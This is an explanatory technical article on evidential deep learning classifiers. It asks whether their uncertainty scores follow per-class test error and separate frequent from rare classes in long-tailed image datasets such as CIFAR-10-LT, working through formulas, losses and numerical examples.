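# Evidential uncertainty in deep classifiers: does it track test error by class, and can it tell frequent classes from rare ones?

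## Uncertainty scores, unequal classes and how the two are compared

A classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers also output an uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. One type, the evidential classifier, outputs an amount of support for each class and computes its uncertainty score from the total. In *Trustworthy Long-Tailed Classification*, Li, Han and colleagues (2021) applied this method to data in which some classes have many training examples and others very few. They reported that the score, averaged within each class, followed test errors more closely than rival scores did, and concluded that it makes frequent and rare classes easy to tell apart.

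### Why softmax is a poor statement of doubt

Most classifiers end in a softmax function. The network computes one raw number zₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax output has the form of a probability distribution, but its largest entry is not necessarily the chance that the prediction is right. The exponential grows fast, so modest differences between logits become near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between logits, so it discards any information in their overall size. Logits of 1 and 0 produce the same output as logits of 101 and 100.

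Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. Its top probability averaged 91% on the noise, compared with 86% on real digits that it got wrong. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain that this can happen far from the training data because the network is a single fitted function, and softmax can turn that function's value there into a probability close to 1. More accurate networks can also be overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer one on the same images. The deeper network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence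 roughly matched its accuracy.

### Missing data and ambiguous inputs

A softmax output of 50% for each of two classes can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the thing itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an example of each. Uncertainty about a fair coin toss is aleatoric, because nobody can do better than even odds. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would resolve it.

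In image classification, aleatoric uncertainty comes from similar-looking classes, noisy images and wrong labels, while epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little data like the input. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, note that most current discussions treat the standard evidential score as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two.

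Classifiers make errors both on classes with few training images and on classes that look like another class. Having few images ought to raise epistemic uncertainty, while looking like another class raises aleatoric uncertainty however many images the class has.

### Long-tailed data

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have most of the training examples and many classes have only a few each. The imbalance ratio is the number of training examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. It is 500 for iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs with 8,142 classes.

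To control the ratio, researchers thin out a balanced dataset. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, did this to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small colour training images, in 10 and 100 classes. Their long-tailed versions now go by the names CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. Baltaci, Oksuz and colleagues (2023), in *Class Uncertainty*, write the rule as follows, with K classes numbered from 0, N images per class in the balanced set and imbalance ratio r:

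n(c) = N × r^(−c/(K−1))

Each class is smaller than the one before it by the same factor. CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 100 has classes of these sizes:

5,000, 2,997, 1,797, 1,077, 646, 387, 232, 139, 83, 50

The three largest hold 79% of the images. CIFAR-100-LT at the same ratio runs from 500 images down to 5.

The test set usually stays balanced, with 1,000 images per class in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100, so that every class counts equally. An ordinary network therefore learns class frequencies that don't hold in the test set, and it favours the large classes. Cui and colleagues' standard softmax network had an error rate of 6.6% when trained on balanced CIFAR-10 and 29.6% when trained on the version with ratio 100. For CIFAR-100, the error rates were 29.1% and 61.7%. Imbalance explains only part of the increase, because the thinned CIFAR-10 also has only a quarter as many training images.

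Papers usually report results separately for head, medium and tail classes. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2019) defines head classes as those with more than 100 training images, medium classes as those with 20 to 100 and tail classes as those with fewer than 20. These cutoffs give CIFAR-100-LT at ratio 100 35 head, 35 medium and 30 tail classes. They give CIFAR-10-LT no tail classes, because its smallest class has 50 images, so any paper that reports tail results for that dataset uses different cutoffs. Liu and colleagues also built ImageNet-LT, which has 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 5 and 1,280 images per class. On this dataset, a plain network correctly classified 40.9% of head-class test images and 0.4% of tail-class ones.

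### The rival estimators

The score that takes the least compute is maximum class probability (MCP), the largest softmax output. A low MCP means high uncertainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for other methods.

Predictive entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, uses the whole softmax vector. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MCP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 because the second output spreads the remaining probability over more classes. When a single network supplies the vector, the faults of softmax affect entropy just as they affect MCP.

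Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani keep it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times, average the outputs and take their spread as a sign of uncertainty about the model.

A deep ensemble replaces the repeated passes with several separately trained networks, an approach that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Baltaci and colleagues train five networks, average their probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. This entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Two networks that both output (0.5, 0.5) have the same average, and so the same entropy, as two that output (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only the second pair's disagreement indicates missing knowledge.

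Distance-based scores measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's feature space. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2020) gives each class a centre and uses the distance to the nearest centre as the uncertainty. Other versions fit a probability density to each class's features or compare inputs through a similarity function, as Gaussian processes do. Methods built on class centres or densities need only one pass, like an evidential classifier, but their reliability depends on the architecture and the training choices, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). A centre or density estimated from five tail-class images is also likely to be rough.

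### How to grade a score

Suppose a classifier has made eight predictions, three of them wrong:

| Input | Prediction | Uncertainty | Confidence (1 − uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | right | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | right | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| E | wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| F | right | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| G | right | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| H | right | 0.05 | 0.95 |

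Failure prediction means using the score to tell wrong predictions from right ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. The three wrong predictions here (A, C and E) and the five right ones make 15 pairs. A has a higher uncertainty than all five right predictions, C than four and E than three, so the AUC is 12/15, or 80%. Random scores would give 50% on average. Even MCP does well by this measure on balanced data. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, although the probabilities were far too high on the wrong predictions.

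FPR-95 is the share of correct predictions that a user would flag after setting the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones. With three errors, that means catching all three. The threshold has to drop to 0.30, which also flags B and D, two of the five correct predictions, so FPR-95 is 40%. A lower value is better. The measure depends heavily on the most confident mistakes, in this case E.

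Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues sort the n predictions into M bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin B by its size:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − mean confidence(B)|

With two bins split at a confidence of 0.5, the lower bin holds A, B and C, with accuracy 0.33 and mean confidence 0.27. The upper bin holds the other five, with accuracy 0.80 and mean confidence 0.79. The expected calibration error (ECE) is about 3%.

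These measures can give very different results. Halving every uncertainty in the table would not change their order, so the AUC and FPR-95 would stay the same, but the ECE would rise to 17%. If every prediction had a confidence of 0.625, the classifier's overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero and the AUC would be 50%. A low ECE is therefore not evidence that a score can distinguish errors from correct predictions.

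Comparing whole classes takes a different tool. Class-average uncertainty is the mean score over the inputs of one class, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the order of the classes by average uncertainty agrees with their order by test error. Take five classes with average uncertainties of 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 and test errors of 5%, 12%, 10%, 40% and 70%. The second and third classes have swapped places in the error ranking. With d for the difference between a class's two ranks, the correlation is

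ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means there is no monotonic relation. Baltaci and colleagues chose this measure because training methods that favour some classes over others need at least the right ranking. The measure does not show whether an uncertainty of 0.45 corresponds to an error rate of 45%.

### Three separate questions

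A rank correlation across classes can show whether average uncertainty rises with a class's error. It matters which images are averaged, because the network has already had the chance to fit the training images. Li and colleagues average over test images, and Baltaci and colleagues over training images.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient cares about the reliability of her own test result, and much less about the test's average reliability. Good class averages can make a score look better at identifying individual errors than it is. Suppose two classes have 100 test images each, with 10 errors in the first and 50 in the second, and the score is 0.2 for every image in the first class and 0.6 for every image in the second. Within each class, the score carries no information about which predictions are wrong. Yet the failure-prediction AUC over all 200 images is 74%, counting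 ties as half, because most of the errors are in the second class. Li and colleagues report failure prediction within the head, medium and tail regions as well as overall, which removes part of this effect.

Tail detection tests whether an uncertainty score reveals that a class is rare. Its positive cases are inputs from tail classes, whether or not the classifier gets them right. An earlier paper, *Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* (2019), claimed that under-represented classes have higher uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout, which is plausible if the score responds to missing data. But a rare class does not always have a higher test error. On CIFAR-100-LT, Baltaci and colleagues found three classes with 323, 66 and 12 training images and very similar test errors. A score that followed test error perfectly would have nearly the same average for all three, so it could not show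 which one had 12 images. A score that responded only to the amount of training data would separate them, but it would follow test error less closely.

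## How an evidential classifier computes its uncertainty

Most evidential classifiers follow the design in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018), which replaces the softmax of an ordinary network with a function whose outputs are never negative. Each of the K outputs is treated as evidence for one of the K classes, and simple arithmetic converts them into class probabilities and an uncertainty score.

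### From logits to a score

The network computes a logit zₖ for each class, as a softmax classifier does. An activation function then converts each logit into evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. Sensoy and colleagues use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything else follows from the evidence:

- Dirichlet parameters: αₖ = eₖ + 1
- Dirichlet strength: S = Σ αₖ = K + Σ eₖ
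- belief mass: bₖ = eₖ / S
- uncertainty mass: u = K / S
- expected probability: p̂ₖ = αₖ / S = (eₖ + 1) / S

The K belief masses and u add up to 1. With no evidence for any class, S equals K and u is 1. As the total evidence grows, u falls towards 0. The expected probability of class k also equals bₖ + u/K, which is the class's own belief mass plus an equal share of the uncommitted mass u. The classifier predicts the class with the most evidence.

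Unlike softmax, these formulas use the overall size of the logits, so they can distinguish two outputs whose logits differ by the same amount. With ReLU evidence, logits of 1 and 0 give S = 3, u = 0.67 and expected probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Logits of 101 and 100 give S = 203, u = 0.01 and two probabilities very close to 0.50, because there is a lot of evidence and it is divided almost evenly between the two classes.

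Gao and colleagues suggest reading eₖ as a number of observations of class k, but the network learns to output this number rather than counting training images. According to *Evidential Turing Processes* (2021), the variance of the distribution the network outputs for an input does not vanish as the training set grows.

The size of u also depends on the activation function. Two common alternatives to ReLU are softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), and the plain exponential. If one of ten classes has a logit of 3 and the other nine have strongly negative logits, the evidence for the leading class is 3 with ReLU, 3.05 with softplus and 20.1 with the exponential, so u is 0.77, 0.77 and 0.33 respectively. Networks trained with different activations would learn different logits, but the formulas don't guarantee that their values of u would agree.

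### What the two theories contribute

The idea of uncommitted mass comes from Dempster-Shafer theory. Ordinary probability divides a total of one among the individual classes. Dempster-Shafer theory also allows mass on sets of classes, and mass on the set of all classes represents ignorance. Li and colleagues use the theory's rule for combining masses from several sources to merge several classifiers.

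Subjective logic adds a base rate and a link to a standard probability distribution. Audun Jøsang, who developed it, calls one holder's belief about a question an "opinion" in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. An opinion consists of the belief masses, the uncertainty mass and a base rate for each outcome. Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, use the example of a six-coloured die that may be loaded. Before the first throw, u is 1 and each colour has a base rate of 1/6. Each throw adds evidence for a colour and lowers u. The projected probability of a colour is its belief mass plus its base rate times u, so the base rates matter less as the evidence builds up. An evidential classifier normally uses equal base rates of 1/K, which produce the u/K term above.

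The standard distribution is the Dirichlet, a distribution over whole sets of class probabilities. A softmax output is a single vector such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), whereas a Dirichlet gives a density to every possible vector:

D(p | α) ∝ p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1)

When every parameter is 1, all vectors are equally likely and u = 1. Raising one parameter moves the density towards vectors that favour that class, and raising the total narrows the density. The probability of class k has mean p̂ₖ and variance p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1). Given the base rates and the constant in the formula for u, each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet, so the network can output either and the user can compute the other.

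The standard classifier uses only part of this system. It assigns mass to single classes and to the full set, but not to a pair such as "cat or dog". Van der Heijden and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a colour-blind observer who can't tell red from green. An opinion without mass on pairs has to record equal evidence for red and green, as if the observer had seen both equally often.

### Three worked examples

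| Classes | Evidence | S | u | Top belief mass | Top expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 for one class | 50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 20 for each of two classes | 50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 40 for one class | 140 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Sensoy and colleagues use the first case. The leading class has 41 of the 50 units of Dirichlet strength and the other nine classes have 1 each, so each of those nine has an expected probability of 0.02.

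Splitting the same evidence equally between two classes leaves u at 0.20, because u depends only on the total. The classifier has no basis for choosing between the two, and it will be wrong at least about half the time if such images belong to each class equally often. The largest expected probability, however, falls from 0.82 to 0.42, and the entropy of the expected probabilities would rise.

In *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018) distinguish a lack of evidence, which they call vacuity, from conflicting evidence, which they call dissonance. Vacuity is the uncertainty mass u. Dissonance is high when different classes have similar belief masses. By their formula, the even split has a dissonance of 0.80, while a split of 39 to 1 has a dissonance of 0.04. Vacuity is 0.20 in both cases.

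Since p̂ₖ = bₖ + u/K and no belief mass can exceed 1 − u, the top probability is at most 1 − u + u/K. It is therefore always low when u is high, but it can be high or low when u is low.

With 100 classes, the same 40 units of evidence give u = 0.71. The formula adds 1 to each class's evidence, which now adds 100 to the total instead of 10. Reaching u = 0.20 would take 400 units of evidence. A value of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore does not mean the same as 0.5 on CIFAR-100, and a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to the other. Within one trained classifier, K is fixed, so u still ranks inputs by their total evidence.

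### How training sets the amount of evidence

The training data contain class labels but no correct values of u, so the network learns how much evidence to output by minimizing a loss that compares its Dirichlet distribution with the label. Sensoy and colleagues give three such losses. In each, t is the true class, and yₖ is 1 when k = t and 0 otherwise.

The marginal likelihood loss averages the true class's probability over the Dirichlet and takes the negative logarithm:

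L = −log p̂ₜ = log S − log αₜ

The expected cross-entropy takes the logarithm first and then averages:

L = ψ(S) − ψ(αₜ)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The third loss is the squared distance between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet:

L = Σₖ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)]

In this sum, the error term (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² falls when evidence for the true class rises or evidence for the strongest wrong class falls. The other term, the Dirichlet variance, falls as S grows. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance term is always smaller than the error term for the same class, so fitting the labels takes priority over reducing the variance. They chose the squared-error loss because the other two losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results.

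With ten classes, the losses for a single image are:

| Loss | 40 units for the true class | No evidence | 40 units for one wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.20 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 0.20 | 2.83 | 4.48 |
| Expected squared error | 0.04 | 0.98 | 1.64 |
| KL penalty at full weight | 0 | 0 | 13.42 |

All three losses are lowest for correct evidence, higher for no evidence, and highest for wrong evidence, so training encourages the network to output little evidence when it is likely to be wrong. This effect can be too weak. Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. If only a few sixes also have a large circle, reducing that evidence would raise the loss on the many zeros by more than it lowered the loss on those sixes, so the network keeps producing the misleading evidence.

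They therefore add a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The calculation first resets the true class's parameter to 1, which removes the correct evidence. It then measures how far the remaining Dirichlet is from the uniform one:

total loss = Σᵢ Lᵢ + λₜ Σᵢ KL[Dir(α̃ᵢ) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)]

The sums run over the training images i, and α̃ᵢ is the parameter vector after the reset. The penalty adds to the loss only when there is evidence for a wrong class. Its weight, λₜ = min(1, t/10), grows over the first ten epochs, where t is the epoch number and an epoch is one pass through the training set. A full-strength penalty from the start could drive the evidence for difficult images to zero before the network had learned to classify them.

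At full weight, the penalty can be much larger than the squared error, as in the last column of the table, where the penalty is 13.42 and the squared error is 1.64. If an ambiguous image gets 20 units of evidence for the true class and 20 for a lookalike, the squared error is 0.53 and the penalty is 8.84, for a total loss of 9.37. With no evidence for any class, the total is 0.98. A network that often confuses two classes can therefore reduce its loss by producing less evidence for both, which raises u regardless of how many training images the classes have.

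*Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) argues that this penalty mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The penalty lowers evidence near the boundaries where classes overlap, so low Dirichlet strength tends to accompany misclassification. This partly fixes the problem in the second worked example, because training discourages an even 20/20 split. It also makes u harder to interpret as a measure of missing knowledge alone.

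The activation function can interfere with learning too. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) shows that an image with zero evidence for every class produces no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the network. With ReLU, this happens whenever all the logits are zero or negative. A training image like this keeps u = 1 unless updates from other images change its evidence. With softplus or the exponential, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the evidence does. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100, the original combination of ReLU and squared error reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax network. Gao and colleagues report that most recent work uses softplus or the exponential.

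### The first experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on small networks and simple images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their classifier was 99.3% accurate, against 99.4% for softmax. When trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it reached 83%, compared with 76% for softmax, 79% for a deep ensemble and 84% for dropout.

They tested the uncertainty by giving the digit classifier pictures of letters and the CIFAR classifier images from the five classes it had not seen. In both cases the evidential predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of the other methods. They also tested the classifiers on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. Dropout was more accurate on the altered digits but stayed overconfident, while the evidential classifier became much more uncertain on its wrong predictions.

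These comparisons measure the entropy of the class probabilities p̂ for every method, because the other methods have no uncertainty mass u. The results are therefore evidence more about p̂ than about u. One test used u directly. When the classifier rejected every prediction with u above a threshold, accuracy on the rest increased as the threshold fell. None of the experiments used long-tailed data.

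### Uncertainty for an input and for a class

The classifier computes a single uncertainty mass, u, for each input. An image of a cat has one u, with no separate values for "cat" and "dog". When u is averaged by class, the class determines only which images are included in the average.

Other quantities, such as the belief mass bₖ and the Dirichlet variance, do have a value for each class on each input. In the first worked example, the Dirichlet standard deviation is 0.054 for the leading class. In the even split, it is 0.069 for each of the two leading classes and 0.020 for each of the other eight.

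Duan, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, build a class-level measure from these variances. They consider a picture of a vehicle that could be a car or a truck but is clearly not a cat or a dog. A single score for the image doesn't show which classes cause the doubt. Their total uncertainty for class k on one input is p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ), which they divide into two parts:

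aleatoric: S/(S + 1) × p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)

epistemic: 1/(S + 1) × p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)

The epistemic part is the Dirichlet variance, and its share of the total shrinks as evidence grows. Summed over all ten classes, it is 0.0064 in the first worked example and 0.0126 in the even split. This version of epistemic uncertainty is therefore higher when the evidence conflicts, although u is the same in both cases. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) propose variance-based measures of the same general kind for any distribution over class probabilities.

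Duan and colleagues use the exponential of each network output as a Dirichlet parameter, without adding 1. The expected probabilities are then identical to softmax outputs, and the marginal likelihood loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Since that loss depends only on the ratios between the parameters, the KL penalty is the only part of their supervised loss that controls S.

They tested the measures on image collections in which the training and test pictures differ in style, such as artworks and clip art. The sum over classes detected errors about as well as entropy-based measures. On the 65-class Office-Home collection, the average AUC was 83.3% for their aleatoric score and 83.0% for the entropy-based one. The corresponding epistemic scores had AUCs of 82.0% and 81.7%, respectively. The covariances between classes also identified classes that look alike. In the clip art, computer and monitor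 were the most strongly linked pair.

Duan and colleagues also average the class-level values over a whole dataset. Their average for "cat" covers images of every class and shows how often "cat" is a plausible but uncertain answer, whereas the average of u within the "cat" class covers only cat images and includes doubt about any class.

Variance can understate uncertainty for classes to which the network rarely gives much probability. Toure and Stephens (2026) point out in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that variance can't exceed p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ), so it goes to zero with the mean probability. If a network confidently assigns a tail-class image to a head class, the tail class's variance on that image is close to zero. Toure and Stephens instead divide the variance by twice the mean probability, using repeated random passes through a network. For a Dirichlet, that quotient is (1 − p̂ₖ)/(2(S +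 1)). In the first worked example, it is 0.0018 for the leading class and 0.0096 for each of the nine classes without evidence. This reverses the order given by the variance, but the nine classes still can't be told apart.

In a Dirichlet distribution with a fixed S, two classes with the same expected probability must have the same variance, even if the network was trained on thousands of images of one and five of the other.

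### Changing the constant in the formula

The K in the numerator of u is a choice. Subjective logic has a general prior weight W, which determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh the base rates:

bₖ = eₖ / (Σ eⱼ + W), u = W / (Σ eⱼ + W), p̂ₖ = (eₖ + W/K) / (Σ eⱼ + W)

Setting W = K gives the standard formulas. In *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022) call this choice unnatural when there are many classes. With K = 100, if all of 100 observations belong to one class, that class still gets a probability of only about one half. Fixing W at 2 avoids this, but then the Dirichlet is no longer uniform when there is no evidence. They propose a weight that starts at K and falls quickly towards 2 as evidence arrives. With their formula, 40 units of evidence for one class give u = 0.048 for either 10 or 100 classes, while the standard formula gives 0.20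 for 10 classes and 0.71 for 100.

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *R-EDL*, use the same 100-class objection to argue that the user should tune W. They write λ = W/K, so the Dirichlet parameters become αₖ = eₖ + λ and S becomes Σ eₖ + λK. On CIFAR-10 they chose λ = 0.1 by validation accuracy, so W = 1. With 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the top probability is 0.98 and the uncertainty mass W/S is 0.024.

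Chen and colleagues still write u = K/S, which gives 0.24 for the same evidence and 10 when there is no evidence. Because this value can exceed one, it can't be a share of a total of one. Multiplying it by λ gives the proper uncertainty mass and doesn't change how the inputs rank by uncertainty.

R-EDL also removes the variance term from the squared-error loss, on the ground that the term rewards ever more evidence and so encourages overconfidence. Removing it reduces the incentive to increase evidence but does not eliminate it, because the error term also approaches zero only as the evidence for the true class grows to infinity.

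On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 83.6% with the standard method to 90.1% with R-EDL. It was 88.5% when Chen and colleagues only removed the variance term and 90.0% when they only changed λ from 1, so either change alone achieved most of the gain. When the uncertainty mass was used to separate right predictions from wrong ones, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 97.8% to 99.0%. Some of that increase comes from the higher accuracy, because a random score gets an area equal to the share of correct predictions.

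For a fixed set of evidence values, changing W can change which of two classes has the higher average u, even though it never changes which of two images has the higher u. Suppose that in a 100-class problem, class A has two test images with evidence totals of 0 and 100, and class B has two with totals of 30 each. With W = 100, the average u is 0.75 for A and 0.77 for B. With W = 10, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, the averages are 0.55 and 0.25, so A becomes the more uncertain class. A rank correlation between class averages and test errors therefore depends partly on W.

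## What decides how much evidence a class receives

If evidence were a count, as the word suggests, a class with few training images would receive little evidence and its images would have a high u. For example, a ten-class Dirichlet could start with every parameter at 1 and add 1 to a class's parameter for each training image of that class. After n images of one class, u would be 10/(10 + n). In CIFAR-10-LT at ratio 100, u would be 0.17 for the smallest class (50 images) and 0.002 for the largest (5,000 images).

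An evidential classifier learns to output whatever evidence lowers its training loss instead of performing this update. The loss has no term for class size.

### The loss when the label is certain

Take an image whose label is beyond doubt, and suppose the network puts all its evidence on the true class. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, including the variance term, then simplifies to

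L = (K − 1)(K + 2) / (S(S + 1))

More correct evidence always lowers the loss, so the minimum lies at infinite evidence, where u is zero. With ten classes, the loss falls to 0.011 at S = 100 and 0.0001 at S = 1,000, and the KL penalty stays at zero. The other two losses also fall as correct evidence grows, roughly in proportion to (K − 1)/S.

Extra images of the same kind do not move this minimum. Five identical images add 5L to the total loss and 5,000 add 5,000L, but both sums are lowest at the same S. If training could reach the minimum, a class with five such images and a class with 5,000 would both end with u = 0 on their training images.

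In practice, training stops long before that. The loss falls much more slowly as evidence grows, at a rate of 0.19 per unit of evidence when S is 10 but only 0.0017 when S is 50. The final amount of evidence therefore depends on the number of epochs, the step size, the activation function and any penalty on the network's weights.

### How class size enters indirectly

A class with 5,000 images produces 100 times as many gradient updates per epoch as a class with 50. In a simplified model, each class has its own logit, and plain gradient descent adjusts it once for every training image of that class. For large S, the loss above is close to (K − 1)(K + 2)/S². With ReLU or softplus evidence, S then grows as the fourth root of the number of updates, so 100 times as many updates make S about 3.2 times as large. With exponential evidence, S grows as the square root, so the same increase in updates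 makes S 10 times as large.

Real networks share most of their parameters between classes, and many optimisers rescale the gradients, so these factors do not predict the values of u in real networks. But they show that class size can push u in the expected direction without any count of examples in the network. In this model, showing the same 50 images 100 times as often would lower u as much as collecting 4,950 new ones, although the repeats add no information.

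Class size also affects generalisation, and a low u on training images does not guarantee a low u on test images. A network that has seen five photographs of a species may learn features that a sixth lacks. The sixth might then receive little evidence for any class, so u would be high, consistent with the intuition. Or it might share features with a frequent class and receive a lot of evidence for that class, so u would be low and the prediction wrong. Sensoy and colleagues' sixes with a large circle are an example of this.

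The third influence is the class proportions in the training set. When examples from two classes look alike, the network has to assign them the same opinion, and the more frequent class has more influence on it.

### Two classes that overlap at 99 to 1

The following calculation illustrates that case with the formulas of Sensoy and colleagues. A classifier has two classes, one frequent and one rare. The network cannot tell some of their images apart, so it must output a single opinion for all of them. In the training set, 99% of these images belong to the frequent class and 1% to the rare class. The loss is the expected squared error plus the KL penalty at its full weight of 1.

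It turns out to be best to give the rare class no evidence at all. The frequent class then has a Dirichlet parameter of S − 1, the rare class has a parameter of 1, and the average loss per image is

L(S) = 2[0.99 + 0.01(S − 1)²]/S² + 2(S − 1)/[S²(S + 1)] + 0.01[ln(S − 1) − 1 + 1/(S − 1)]

The terms are, in order, the squared error of the expected probabilities, the Dirichlet variance and the KL penalty. The penalty applies only to the 1% of images with the rare label, for which all the evidence is wrong.

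| Evidence for the frequent class | S | u | Error and variance | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.065 |
| 24 | 26 | 0.08 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| 98 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.056 |

The exact minimum is at S = 25.6, where u is 0.08 and the frequent class has a probability of 0.96. The classifier confidently mislabels any rare-class image that falls in this region. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it applies too rarely to outweigh the gain on the other 99% of images.

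The same calculation for other proportions gives the following minima:

| Frequent : rare | Best S | u | Probability of the frequent class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 90 : 10 | 6.4 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 99 : 1 | 25.6 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 100 : 0 | no limit | 0 | 1 |

The minimum depends only on the proportions of frequent and rare images in a region, so a region with 99 frequent images and one rare image has the same minimum as a region with 9,900 and 100.

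Training on long-tailed data and testing on balanced data makes this worse. Suppose the frequent class has 99 times as many training images as the rare one, and the same fraction of each class falls in the shared region. A balanced test set then contains equal numbers of both classes in that region, and the classifier gets half of these images wrong, with u = 0.08. If the training set were also balanced, the best u would be 0.89, so the imbalance lowers the uncertainty on the images where a warning would be most useful.

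A u of 0.08 could still be higher than the u of images that occur only in the frequent class, so ranking images by u might place those in the region among the more uncertain. But the ranking could not separate the region's rare-class images from its frequent-class images, because they all have the same u.

The amount of evidence also depends on the penalty weight. Cutting the weight to a tenth raises the best S for the 99-to-1 case to about 71 and lowers u to about 0.03. With no penalty, the best opinion has infinite evidence in a ratio of 99 to 1, and u is zero.

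### Does the score measure missing knowledge?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a learner gains information. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman turned this into two requirements in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022). The uncertainty should fall on average as the training set grows, and the distribution over class probabilities should narrow to a single point with unlimited data. They argued that evidential training cannot meet both requirements, because the distribution collapses to a point even when data are scarce if there is no penalty on evidence, and stays spread out however much data there is if the penalty is heavy.

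They also claimed that a light penalty violates the first requirement. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found an error in the proofs for both light and heavy penalties. The proofs treat the entropy of a single-point distribution as zero, when it is minus infinity. Once this is corrected, the claim about light penalties no longer holds, but the conclusion about heavy ones does, and Shen and colleagues extend it to a penalty of any size.

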